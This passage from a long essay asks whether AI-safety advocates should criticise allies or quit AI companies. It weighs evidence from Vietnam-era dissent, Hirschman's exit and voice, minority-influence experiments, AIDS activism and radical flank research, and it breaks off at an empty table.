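The government also used its doubters to calm the public. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had doubts, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, including meetings with angry Quakers and academics. The doubters had orders to keep such people away from the policy-makers. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for adding a question mark to the title. Critics of AI companies today similarly charge that safety-minded staff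 reassure people who would otherwise object, whatever those staff believe privately.

Thomson knew these people well, but he was explaining a failure that he had taken part in, and he had no senior official who resigned in protest to compare them with. He also conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) describes Ball's opposition as phased and sometimes inconsistent. Ball left quietly in 1966 and kept the full extent of his dissent to himself, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Officials did have reason to fear losing their effectiveness. Paul Kattenburg, the State Department's most experienced Vietnam expert, kept expressing his doubts and ended up in a consular post in Guyana, according to the same article.

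The trap doesn't explain every silence. Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, believed by 1967 that the war was unwinnable, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021). He said nothing publicly even after he had moved to the World Bank and Richard Nixon had become president, when he had little inside influence on the war left to protect. He first explained his silence as respect for the president he had served, which is closer to loyalty than to protecting influence.

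### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) draws on Thomson's article. It is about the choice between leaving a failing organisation (exit) and objecting from inside (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian state railway, which stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry instead. The customers who cared most about quality left first. The railway could survive without their money, and it no longer had to listen to their complaints.

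The same could happen at an AI company. If the employees who care most about safety resign, the company may replace them easily and face less argument afterwards. This is probably the best reason to doubt Elmore's advice that they should quit.

But objections have more force when the person making them might leave. Managers can ignore an employee's objections if they know she will stay. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treated this as a bargain in which leaders can prevent a departure by changing a policy, and voice gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 10 if a researcher left and 3 if it made the policy change she wants. The company is 7 better off making the change and keeping her, so she can bargain for a share of that gain.

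Hirschman thought that exit could also be too easy, because people who lose nothing by leaving seldom bother to argue first. The more recent article *Taking Voice Seriously* instead predicts trouble when leaving is possible but difficult. It predicts that leaders will respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all. An AI researcher who could find another job tomorrow, but would lose valuable shares by taking it, may be in the difficult middle position. The article is about public services, however, and nobody seems to have tested its prediction on AI companies.

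Loyalty delays exit, because a loyal member stays longer than the quality of the organisation justifies in the hope of putting it right. This gives voice time to work, but loyalty can also delay voice. Hirschman's example was immigrants to the United States, who had sacrificed so much to get there that they felt compelled to like it and put off admitting doubts. He expected them to object with unusual force once they could no longer suppress those doubts, because they wanted the country to live up to its image. Someone who spent years preparing for a job in AI safety may go through the same stages.

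Hirschman took up Thomson's question of why American officials so rarely resigned in protest, which seemed odd in a country founded by emigrants. He added that colleagues can discount what an official dissenter like Ball says because they know before the meeting what it will be. Hirschman thought that a respected member often needed to leave publicly, as well as others objecting from inside.

He also explained why such departures are hardest when the stakes are highest. A customer who stops buying a bad product escapes it, but an official who resigns still lives in a country at war. If an organisation can do enormous harm, its members may feel they have to stay to prevent the worst, and this reason seems stronger as its conduct gets worse. An employee who believes that AI could kill everyone is in this position. The more reckless the company is, the more useful a careful person inside it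 appears to be, so by this reasoning no amount of recklessness justifies leaving. Anyone who stays for this reason would benefit from writing down in advance what would make them leave.

Hirschman compared immigrants, who soon stop caring about the place they left, with émigrés, who keep fighting it from abroad. Rotblat had to act like an immigrant in 1944 because security officers forbade him to explain why he was leaving. Employees who give a public warning when they leave an AI company are acting like émigrés.

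The book also supports another argument against joining AI companies. Advocates of Black Power had complained that white institutions picked out a few promising Black people and left the rest weaker. Hirschman agreed that letting a talented few rise can make the powerful more secure than strict separation would, and cited the adoption of promising lower-class children in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. A company that hires the AI safety movement's best researchers may weaken the movement in the same way, whether or not it means to. The comparison fails if those researchers change the company a lot.

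The political theorist Brito Vieira later argued that Hirschman's scheme leaves too little room for silence, and that an organisation may welcome the quiet exit of a few prominent dissenters because it relieves pressure from inside. Hirschman had originally treated the time and effort of objecting as a drawback, but in a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he discussed situations in which it becomes a benefit because people can find protest rewarding in itself. This helps explain why critics carry on when they are unlikely to succeed, and it means that their persistence is weak evidence that the criticism works.

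Dowding and colleagues (2000) reviewed thirty years of research and called the results "somewhat disappointing", given how perceptive the original idea was. They blamed Hirschman's simple terms, which cover several kinds of exit and voice that researchers need to separate before they can test anything. His book is useful for working out what an employee's choice depends on, but not for predicting which choice will work.

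### Whether a minority can change minds

Psychologists could test part of the question directly. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a majority that was plainly wrong. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a minority could influence a majority, as Macmillan's *Minority Influence* explains. According to *Minority Influence* (2016), a handbook chapter, Moscovici wanted to know how a person or school of thought without authority or credibility can sometimes succeed.

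The experimenters put people in groups of six to judge the colour of 36 blue slides. Four members of each group were real participants and two were actors. A student summary, *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, gives the number of participants as 172. In some groups the actors called every slide green, and in others they called 24 slides green and 12 blue. When the actors were consistent, 8.42% of the participants' answers were green, and about a third of participants answered green at least once. When the actors were inconsistent, 1.25% of the participants' answers were green.

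Moscovici and his colleagues concluded that a consistent style wins people over. Their colour discrimination test suggested that the actors had changed what participants counted as green as well as what participants said aloud. In *Studies in social influence III*, Moscovici and Lage (1976) again found that consistency was the main source of a minority's influence. According to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, Moscovici later wrote that a minority is also helped by confidence, resistance to pressure and appearing to have no selfish motive.

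The effect was small, however, since more than nine in ten answers were still blue. The participants' salaries and friendships also didn't depend on their answers. And because the actors were wrong about the colour, if the experiment shows that persistent people can persuade a group, it shows that they can persuade it of something false. A campaigner who never wavers may win converts without making the movement's beliefs more accurate.

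The evidence that minorities change private perception has also weakened. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) showed participants blue slides and asked what colour they saw on a white screen after each slide had gone, since blue and green leave different afterimages. The answers shifted when participants thought the person calling the slides green belonged to a minority. The experimenters got the same result when they repeated the study, but other laboratories had mixed results. In 1998 Robin Martin published a series of attempted replications that did not support the original explanation.

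The broader finding has held up better. In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 studies of minority influence and found that consistent minorities had more effect. This influence showed mostly in private answers and in opinions on related subjects, and less in open agreement. Critics of allies may therefore change more minds than anyone can see, although a critic who has changed nobody's mind can claim the same.

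In two papers published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate, arguing against the majority because the experimenters had told them to. The real dissenter led the others to think of more solutions, and more original ones. The devil's advocate tended to make people think of further reasons for what they already believed. Even devil's advocates whom the group knew to agree with the position they argued did worse than dissenters who had not been assigned the role. This fits Thomson's suspicion that giving George Ball the role helped to neutralise him, even though he meant what he said.

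Groups that have made up their minds usually look for information that supports their choice. In 2002 a German team led by Stefan Schulz-Hardt found, in a study of 201 employees and managers, that real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In 2006 the same researchers gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem in which each member knew only some of the relevant facts. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate. So a dissenter who is wrong can still improve a decision by making the others look at the evidence again.

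That is an argument in favour of critics who sometimes overstate their case, but these groups were working on a shared task in the same room, and nobody was accusing anybody of selling out. Assigned critics can also help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than just following an expert's recommendation. A company that sincerely wants criticism can get some benefit from appointing a critic, and probably more from protecting the critics it already has.

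### How groups treat their critics

People take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues named this the intergroup sensitivity effect in 2002. In a typical experiment, Australians read the same harsh remarks about Australians, but some thought an Australian had made them and others thought a foreigner had. Those who thought the critic was Australian were less annoyed and agreed with the criticism more.

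Membership seems to help critics because readers assume that members care about the group. Critics lost much of this advantage when Hornsey's team described them as members with little attachment to the group. In 2013 Sarah Esposo, Hornsey and Jennifer Spoor found that people rejected outside critics whether their arguments were strong or weak. Lukas Thürmer and colleagues reported in 2019 that people prioritized rebutting an outsider's criticism over finishing their own work.

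Hornsey's most relevant study for the AI dispute is *Keeping It In-House*, which he published with five colleagues in 2005. Participants read criticism of their group from another member, who was addressing either the group or outsiders. They reacted worse when the critic was addressing outsiders. The complaint that a critic is airing dirty laundry therefore reflects a real reaction to the choice of audience, separate from any objection to what the critic said.

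Almost everyone in the AI safety movement argues in front of outsiders, because journalists, lobbyists and the companies can read its forums and watch its interviews. Elmore gives up more of the insider's advantage than most, because she denies that the safety staff she criticises are her allies, and they could reasonably conclude that she is no longer one of them. By this account, an employee who objects in a company meeting has the best chance of a patient hearing from colleagues, but that objection is also the easiest for managers to ignore.

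Outsiders may react differently. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, because he was speaking against his own interest. A legislator may likewise trust a safety campaigner more if she criticises her allies. A critic can therefore lose goodwill inside the movement while becoming more credible outside it, and has to decide whose opinion matters more.

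Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez studied a different source of anger in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008). In one of their four experiments, participants did a task that steered them towards accusing a Black man of a crime, then learned about someone who had refused to do it on principle. They disliked this rebel, but people who had only watched did not. In another, participants who gave a speech against their own views disliked someone who had refused to, but uninvolved observers preferred the rebel to a person who had obeyed.

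Monin and his colleagues proposed that people resent the rebel because they expect the rebel to look down on them. The resentment disappeared if participants first wrote about a trait or value important to them, which presumably made them feel less threatened. A critic who wants to persuade company staff might therefore begin with what the staff have done well.

Later work supports part of this explanation. Julia Minson and Monin reported in 2012 that 47% of participants volunteered negative words when asked to describe vegetarians. Those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior used more negative words. In a second study, people rated vegetarians lower after imagining what vegetarians thought of them.

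The rebels in these experiments only refused to take part. Calling a named person a sellout is a more explicit criticism, so it probably causes at least as much resentment. But Monin's team measured how much people liked the rebel, and people can dislike someone who makes them feel guilty and still change their behaviour later. False accusations make people angry too, so defenders of public shaming can't tell from anger alone that an accusation was accurate.

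Dominic Packer's *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008) argues that people who publicly criticize their group often still care about it, though others often take the criticism as proof that they don't. In his model, members who care little about a group and dislike its norms drift away, since arguing is harder than leaving. Members who care a great deal usually conform, but they will object if they believe a norm is harming the group. Packer and Alison Chasteen tested this in 2010 and found that strongly committed members became more willing to disagree when they thought about how a norm could hurt the group as a whole.

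Packer's model fits Hirschman's idea that loyal members object before they leave. It also gives reason not to assume that dissenters are disloyal, though it cannot show why a particular critic dissents. Committed members can be wrong about what is harming the group, and the model does not estimate how often they are.

These results call for some caution because most participants were students who spent an hour with strangers or read about imaginary critics, while people in the AI safety movement have known each other for years. Psychologists also had trouble reproducing findings from this period. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three journals had published in 2008, including the journal that published Monin's paper. Only 36% of the repeat studies gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Many experiments support the finding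 that people prefer criticism from insiders, but psychologists have tested the effect of the audience much less.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make the arguments easier to compare. Suppose a researcher at an AI company expects to have a say in six more safety decisions, with a 10% chance each time of achieving an improvement worth 1. Staying is then worth 6 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.6 on average. If she resigns and speaks out now, she loses her access to the company but has a 5% chance of achieving a change worth 10, such as a new law. Speaking out is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so she should stay, though the difference is small.

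The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Staying | Speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Her chance at each decision is 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Speaking out costs ten colleagues a tenth of their influence | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Speaking out adds a tenth to ten colleagues' influence | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Elmore would dispute the 10%, since she thinks safety staff have almost no influence on what their companies do. Thomson's article gives a reason to lower that figure even for staff whom managers respect. The calculation assumes that the researcher objects all six times. If she saves her influence and objects only three times, staying is again worth 0.3.

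People who defend working at the companies might put her chance well above 10%, while those who think loud resignations work, as Mowshowitz does, would raise the 5% instead. The two choices are equal at 6%.

In the last two rows, each of ten colleagues also has influence worth 0.6. If the resignation makes managers suspicious of everyone who worries about safety, and each colleague loses a tenth of that influence, the total loss is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 that speaking out was worth. Opponents of public infighting expect something like this. Defenders expect the reverse, because managers who have lost one researcher may take the next objection more seriously, as Hirschman's account of exit suggests. Researchers also disagree about whether a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates (the radical flank effect).

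With the original numbers, a researcher who stays has about a 47% chance of at least one small success, while one who speaks out has a 5% chance of achieving anything. Staying can therefore feel more worthwhile, even if speaking out is the better choice on average.

The figures are different for a critic of allies such as Elmore. She has no job inside a company to give up, so only the right-hand column applies to her. A single post from outside is also much less likely to change a law than a resignation is. If its chance were 1%, it would be worth 0.1, and ten insiders would each have to lose only about 2% of their influence to cancel the benefit. She can answer that this loss depends on the 10% she disputes, because insiders with almost no influence have little of it to lose.

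## AIDS activism, 1982 to 1996

Public criticism can reduce or increase insiders' influence, and in the American AIDS movement it did both. The writer Larry Kramer was usually the critic. He helped found two organisations in New York, attacked the first for timidity, and later broke with leading members of the second because he thought access to officials had made them self-important.

### Gay Men's Health Crisis

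Kramer had written a successful film and then a 1978 novel, *Faggots*, which mocked the sex lives of gay New Yorkers. Some of them disliked him for the novel before anyone had heard of AIDS. In August 1981, two months after the first medical report of the disease, about eighty men discussed it in his apartment. Six men met there again in January 1982 and founded Gay Men's Health Crisis (GMHC), according to POZ's *Boys Night Out*. Its president was Paul Popham, a Wall Street executive and former Green Beret who hid his homosexuality at work. GMHC's hotline took about 100 calls on its first day.

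In March 1983 Kramer published "1,112 and Counting" in the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper. The title was the number of serious cases so far. Gay in the 80s' *1983. HIV/AIDS* (2015) reprints the article, much of which consists of charges that a reader could check. Kramer wrote that the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had not released almost $8 million it had for AIDS, and that a leading New York cancer hospital still admitted only one dermatology patient a week, although it counted a common AIDS cancer as dermatology. He also criticized gay men who stayed in the closet, gave their money to other charities or complained about giving up careless sex. He asked for volunteers for civil disobedience and said he was not speaking for GMHC.

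People disagree about what the article achieved. Gay in the 80s concludes that it achieved "nothing". But Paul Kawata, who made his career in AIDS organisations, wrote in *My Love Affair with Larry Kramer* (2020) that it changed the course of his life, even though Kramer later hated him. New York had no large protest group until four years after the article appeared.

Kramer broke with GMHC's board that April. Mayor Ed Koch had agreed to a meeting after a 21-month wait, according to Gay City News' *Ed Koch*. Kramer had pressed for the meeting harder than anyone, but the board would not send him. In Schulman's *Interview of Larry Kramer* (2004), he recalled threatening to quit unless he could go, and being astonished when the board let him quit. The threat gave him no bargaining power because the board was willing to lose him.

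Nathan Fain, a journalist and one of the six founders, gave some of the board's reasons for this in a nine-page letter to Kramer on 27 May 1983. The blog mpetrelis published the letter in *ACT UP's Rise Predicted in 1983 Letter to Larry Kramer* (2013). Fain wrote that no sensible person would deny that Kramer's agitation had brought the epidemic more attention. But he complained that Kramer manipulated people's fear, exploited the dead and had boasted of "merchandising the epidemic". He asked Kramer to criticise GMHC's leaders on principle and leave their personalities out of it.

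The board also had practical worries. GMHC needed cooperation from hospitals, donors and city officials, and many of its volunteers and clients could lose a job or a home if their names came out. Scientists had not yet established what caused AIDS, and some members thought that telling gay men to stop having sex was unproven advice that sounded like what gay men's enemies had always said. Kramer wrote in his article that almost everything New York knew about AIDS had come from GMHC, which is good evidence for the board's approach. At its height, the organisation had 300 staff and 8,000 volunteers serving about 10,000 people with HIV.

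Kramer argued that politeness had failed. He told Schulman that he had asked nicely at first, and that the mayor's gay assistant had hung up on him. His friends on the board would not picket or criticise anyone while people they knew were dying. He was right that sex spread the disease, and few historians defend New York's early response. San Francisco had fewer cases and spent far more on them.

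Kramer was right, but he lost influence when he left the GMHC board. While he was at GMHC he used to come home to 30 or 40 telephone messages, and on the day he left the board there were none. "I had destroyed my soapbox," he said. It took him years to regain a platform, partly through *The Normal Heart*, his 1985 play about the quarrel. Fain's letter had suggested that Kramer instead found his own group and take responsibility for what it did. Fain expected Kramer to find hundreds of followers, and admitted that he found this frightening.

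### Learning what to ask for

In March 1987 Kramer telephoned everyone he knew and told them to come to his speech at New York's gay community centre. One attendee estimated in Schneps Media that about 300 people came. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) grew out of that evening. Kramer did not want it to have GMHC's job descriptions and approvals, so almost anyone could start a committee.

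David Barr, an early member, told Michigan Public (2019) that the demonstrations began as a release for anger. Members then realized that they could use the demonstrations as a tactic. They identified the rules and trial procedures that kept drugs from patients, and protested until the people in charge would listen to their proposed changes.

They needed to understand the science to do this. Iris Long, a chemist with no personal link to the epidemic, came to a few meetings, told the members that they knew nothing, and offered to teach them. Her students became the core of the Treatment and Data Committee. One of them, Mark Harrington, had no scientific training and held weekly sessions at his apartment where members assigned themselves immunology textbooks, according to *How ACT UP Changed America* (2021). Kramer remembered an executive at the drug company Bristol-Myers asking him whether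 Harrington was a doctor.

The activists' main target was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States. It had been cautious since 1962, when one of its officials became a national heroine for holding up thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) explains that FDA staff learned from this that they could win praise for stopping a bad drug but not for approving a good one. By the 1970s a new drug took about ten years to reach the market, while people with AIDS in 1988 lived about three years after diagnosis.

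On 11 October 1988, between 1,000 and 1,500 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The organisers had given them a handbook of more than forty pages on how drug approval worked, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). The protesters wanted the agency to approve drugs sooner once there was evidence of safety, to stop giving placebos to people with a fatal disease, and to open trials to women, people of colour and drug users. The organisers had also prepared journalists and found each one someone to interview from their home state. Police arrested about 175 people.

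Within days of the October protest, the FDA announced a rule to speed up approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The protest cannot have caused the rule, because a federal regulation takes more than a week to write and a White House task force on deregulation, led by Vice-President George Bush, had asked for such a rule that summer. WETA nevertheless presents the rule as an astonishing result of the protest. The FDA had already widened access to experimental drugs in 1987, and in July 1988 it had let patients import unapproved drugs for their own use. POZ's *All in Good Time* places the July decision just after demonstrators disrupted a speech by the FDA's head. Eighteen months of pressure may therefore have made the October rule stronger or quicker.

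The activists also had help from people who agreed with them about little else. On the evening of the protest, the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan told one of them on television that a dying man should be free to take any drug he liked. Drug companies had wanted faster approval for years, but according to The Public Interest, consumer advocates and liberal Democrats had always stopped them. Liberals presumably found it harder to refuse people with AIDS than to refuse drug companies.

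A protest in September 1989 was more closely linked to its result. ACT UP members chained themselves to a balcony in the New York Stock Exchange to protest the price of AZT, then the only approved drug against the virus. The drug's maker cut the price by 20% four days later.

### The attacks on Anthony Fauci

Anthony Fauci ran the NIH institute in charge of most AIDS drug trials. He was Kramer's ally in that both wanted to end the epidemic. On 31 May 1988 the *Village Voice* published Kramer's *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci*, in which Kramer called him a murderer and an "incompetent idiot" and compared him to Adolf Eichmann.

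In the letter, Kramer also pointed out that Congress had provided $374 million for AIDS treatment research over four years, yet 11 of the 24 drugs that Fauci's own advisers had named as priorities were not yet in trials. Fauci had asked for 126 new staff, received 11 and, by Kramer's account, told nobody outside the government until a congressional committee questioned him that April. Kramer was angriest about this silence. He was accusing Fauci of something very like Thomson's effectiveness trap.

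Some of Kramer's facts came from GMHC, which he had left five years earlier. He quoted its medical director on AZT and relied on its list of priority drugs. The list included dextran sulfate, which many patients were smuggling in from abroad and which later trials found useless. Those results supported Fauci, who had told Congress that the studies had to be done properly.

In Lederman and Greenspan's *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* (2024), Fauci says that when he ignored the theatrics and listened to what the activists wanted, it made "perfect sense". Trials excluded too many people, patients could not get a drug outside a trial, and they had no say in how trials were designed. He invited the activists in to talk, and says it took weeks, months and years to gain their confidence.

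In June 1989 Fauci publicly backed parallel track, a plan that activists had proposed. It would let patients who could not join a trial get the experimental drug from their own doctors while the trial went on. More than 20,000 people received ddI under an early version of the plan before the FDA approved the drug in 1991. The activists still had no vote on which trials took place, so in May 1990 they protested at the NIH. Kramer thought it was their best demonstration, and complained that the press had gone to cover a fire instead. That year the federal network that ran the trials began to give patients' representatives seats on its committees. Lederman, a researcher in the network, remembered the representatives as committed and knowledgeable colleagues.

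Fauci told this story 35 years later, after he and Kramer had become close friends, and it flatters both of them. He was also under pressure from Congress and a presidential commission, whose June 1988 report included several of ACT UP's demands. But activists and scientists agree on the main point, that the protests got officials' attention and the proposals gave them something to act on.

Scholars disagree about whether the activists' protests or their expertise mattered more. The sociologist Steven Epstein, in *Impure Science* (1996), showed how activists gained credibility with researchers through both protest and study. *Virtual diversity* attributes to Epstein the view that political activism was decisive, but argues that activism could only have got scientists' attention. It holds that researchers changed their methods because the activists had learned enough to propose workable alternatives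 to the trials they objected to.

Kramer's career supports this. He was as angry in 1983 as in 1988, and had facts both times, but by 1988 he also had colleagues who could tell an official which rule to change and would attend a meeting if the official agreed to one. Kramer called this "good cop, bad cop" and said he had learned it in the film business, where one executive cuts everyone's budget, another keeps them happy, and the two compare notes in the evening. People could also switch roles, as Peter Staley did. A former bond trader who negotiated with drug companies, he had also barricaded himself inside one.

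Some ACT UP members objected to any meetings with officials. Kramer remembered answering, "Are you crazy? Of course, you go inside!" The AIDS movement's angriest critic thus disagreed with Elmore, who wants safety-minded staff to leave AI companies. The comparison is imperfect because ACT UP's negotiators were not NIH employees, and every Monday they had to face a room full of people who could tell them that they had conceded too much.

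The effect of protests that made no proposal is harder to assess. In December 1989 demonstrators interrupted a Mass at St Patrick's Cathedral over the Catholic Church's opposition to condoms and abortion, and one of them crumbled a communion wafer. Newspapers condemned them, and many members were terrified. Kramer considered it their most successful action because people were now afraid of them, but did not name anything it had won.

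### The Treatment Action Group

By 1991 the members who went to the meetings and those who stayed outside no longer trusted each other. Maxine Wolfe, a veteran organiser, had warned that access would make the negotiators feel important and begin to see problems as officials did. Thomson had described the same process among doubters in the State Department. The negotiators were mostly white men, and others in ACT UP thought they were paying less attention to women, drug users and poor patients. Some members proposed that nobody meet federal officials for six months.

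The negotiators answered that they had joined to get drugs, and that six months was a long time for someone who was dying. Several of them had HIV themselves. They also thought ACT UP's huge weekly meetings had become a bad place to settle technical questions. In January 1992 a group that included Harrington and Staley left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which people could join only by invitation.

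Kramer had defended the negotiators until then, but he did not forgive them for leaving. He told Schulman that they had become "drunk on hubris" and no longer felt they needed anyone fighting outside. He and Harrington had not spoken for years. In his view, the split destroyed ACT UP by leaving it with only the bad cops. But ACT UP had other troubles. Many of its best people were dead or exhausted, and Bill Clinton's election that November removed an enemy who had united its members.

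TAG's record is the best evidence of whether officials had captured its members. In July 1992 Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves published a long attack on how the NIH organised AIDS research. Congress acted on much of it the next year by giving one office control of the AIDS budget, against the wishes of several institute directors. Activists captured by the NIH would be very unlikely to publish such an attack.

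Critics had a better case in 1994, when TAG asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, without a large trial. Other activists were furious. Six years earlier, the same people had surrounded the FDA to demand faster approvals. TAG's members said evidence had changed their minds. In 1993, a big European trial had found that starting AZT early did not help people live longer, which suggested that patients had been getting drugs quickly without learning whether they worked. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* likewise concludes that early access did not always give patients the best outcome. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995, and the body turned out to absorb the original version poorly.

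TAG also proposed better ways to test the new drugs. Spencer Cox, who had taught himself statistics, designed a trial in which patients kept taking their existing drugs and added either the new one or a placebo. Companies adopted part of his plan. In a trial of ritonavir with about 1,090 very ill patients, 22% of those who received the drug died or developed a new AIDS illness, compared with 38% of those on placebo. Cox had accepted the use of placebos, which ACT UP had wanted to abolish in 1988, and the placebo comparison gave a clear result within months.

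The people who stayed in ACT UP won changes that TAG was not working on. Women in the group had campaigned since 1989 against the government's definition of AIDS, which left out illnesses common in women and drug users and so kept many of them from getting disability benefits. The government widened the definition in January 1993. In 1999 ACT UP members disrupted Al Gore's presidential campaign to protest American pressure on South Africa over cheap AIDS drugs, and the administration backed down within months.

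The activists made mistakes too. Some wanted to stop a federal trial of AZT in pregnant women because they thought researchers cared only about the babies. In 1994, the trial showed that AZT cut the share of babies infected from about 26% to 8%.

### Protest and scientific progress

Kramer told Schulman that every AIDS drug he took existed because of ACT UP. This cannot be true of AZT, which the FDA approved on 20 March 1987, four days before ACT UP's first demonstration. It is also doubtful for the protease inhibitors. By 1989, scientists had worked out the structure of the viral protein that these drugs block, and several companies were racing to make a drug that fitted it. They would probably have succeeded without protests, though activists' pressure for research money may have helped.

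Protest is more likely to have changed how soon patients got the drugs. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits activists with changes that shortened approval by two years or more. Grossman is more careful in *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*, writing that the extent of patients' actual effect on the FDA's decisions "remains unclear". The agency approved ritonavir in 72 days and a similar drug, indinavir, in 42. It used procedures that activists had fought for, but since 1992 it had also been hiring more reviewers with fees from drug companies.

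AIDS deaths in the United States fell from about 51,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997, mainly because of combinations that included the new drugs. That is about 29,000 fewer deaths a year, or roughly 2,400 a month. If activists made the drugs available even three months sooner, they saved about 7,000 lives.

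## Radicals and moderates in animal and climate campaigns, 1984 to 2025

Larry Kramer believed that frightening protests made officials more willing to deal with polite negotiators. The sociologist Herbert Haines had already tried to measure a similar effect in the civil rights movement, in his 1984 article *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*. He coined the term "radical flank effect", which covers both harm and help to moderates. Many people assumed that militants in the 1960s had hurt moderates by scaring white sympathisers away from the whole movement.

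### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines measured support by the money that seven organisations received from outside sources, such as individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations and the government, from 1952 to 1970. He ranked the seven from moderate to radical, starting with the National Urban League and the NAACP and ending with the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and SNCC, John Lewis's organisation. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviewed the book that Haines later wrote on the subject.

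The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply during the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money, because white donors who wanted change but feared militants gave to the organisations that now looked reasonable. He made a similar argument about Congress, which passed the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis and mostly granted what the NAACP and the Urban League had requested for years.

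Haines's figures are weaker than they look in this summary. Morgan points out that 46% of the outside income data was either missing or estimated by Haines himself. Haines also credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but neither group is among the seven whose income he studied.

Better figures would still leave the cause unclear. In the same years, television showed police attacking peaceful marchers and two presidents backed civil rights, so donations to the NAACP might have risen without SNCC. The moderates' success may also have produced the radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already getting most of the attention. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine for activists, nevertheless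 called the theory "fairly well demonstrated in history" based on Haines's work.

Donations are also a questionable measure of a movement's success. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the NAACP changed its agenda earlier in the twentieth century largely because of its biggest funder, a foundation called the Garland Fund. A donor who gives to moderates out of fear of radicals may also want something in return.

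### Francione and the welfare reformers

Haines assumed that money for moderates helped the cause. Gary Francione, an American law professor, thinks it harms the animal movement. In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), he attacked organisations that say they want to end the use of animals but campaign for larger cages and gentler slaughter. He called them "new welfarists".

Francione argues that because animals are legally property, courts applying a ban on unnecessary suffering weigh the animal's interest against the owner's, and the owner nearly always wins. The reforms that get through are therefore mostly ones that cost producers little, or save them money because fewer animals get injured. He also argues that campaigners for these reforms tell shoppers that some meat and eggs are acceptable, so shoppers feel better about buying these products and the industry becomes more secure. He wants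 advocates to spend their time persuading people to become vegan instead.

He often cites a January 2005 letter in which the philosopher Peter Singer and more than a dozen animal organisations expressed "appreciation and support" to the supermarket chain Whole Foods for its new welfare standards. The letter gave a company that sells a lot of meat the thanks of people most of whom thought nobody should eat it. Elmore makes a similar complaint about safety researchers, that they make AI companies look responsible.

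The reformers replied that a hen in a cage today gains nothing from a vegan world that may be generations away. They also argued that most of the public will not accept abolition soon but will vote for better conditions, as Californians did in 2008, and that someone who has accepted that a hen's suffering matters has taken a step towards accepting more. Robert Garner, a political scientist, made some of these arguments in *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), a book in which he and Francione each argued one side.

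Economists have tested parts of this. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk reported in 2011 that when the American press wrote more about the welfare of farm animals, people spent slightly less on pork and poultry and more on food other than meat. That is some evidence against the idea that discussion of welfare reassures shoppers, although press coverage of bad conditions is different from a label that promises good ones. In 2018, Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk studied California's rules on hen housing, which took effect in 2015. They estimated that by the summer of 2016 the state had about 35% fewer laying hens than it would otherwise have had, and that the rules had raised egg prices. This reform was expensive for producers, contrary to Francione's prediction, though eggs from other states replaced some of the lost production.

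Francione can answer that Americans eat far more chicken per person than they did in 1996, after decades of welfare campaigns. The reformers can say that consumption might have been even higher without those campaigns, and that vegans remain a tiny minority despite his efforts. His criticism did not visibly change what the organisations did. In the 2010s the large animal charities put more effort into reform, mainly by pressing companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He did attract a following of vegans who call themselves abolitionists.

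If Francione is right about welfare groups, a positive radical flank effect would hurt his cause by sending them more donors.

### Fictional groups and real surveys

Simpson and colleagues tested a similar situation with 1,116 Americans recruited online, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Participants first read about an activist group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either better farms and less meat-eating or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Its activists either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases called for violence against farmers. All participants then read the same description of a moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals (PACA), which held peaceful demonstrations about conditions on factory farms.

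The table gives average support for PACA on a scale from 1 to 7.

| The other group's agenda | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
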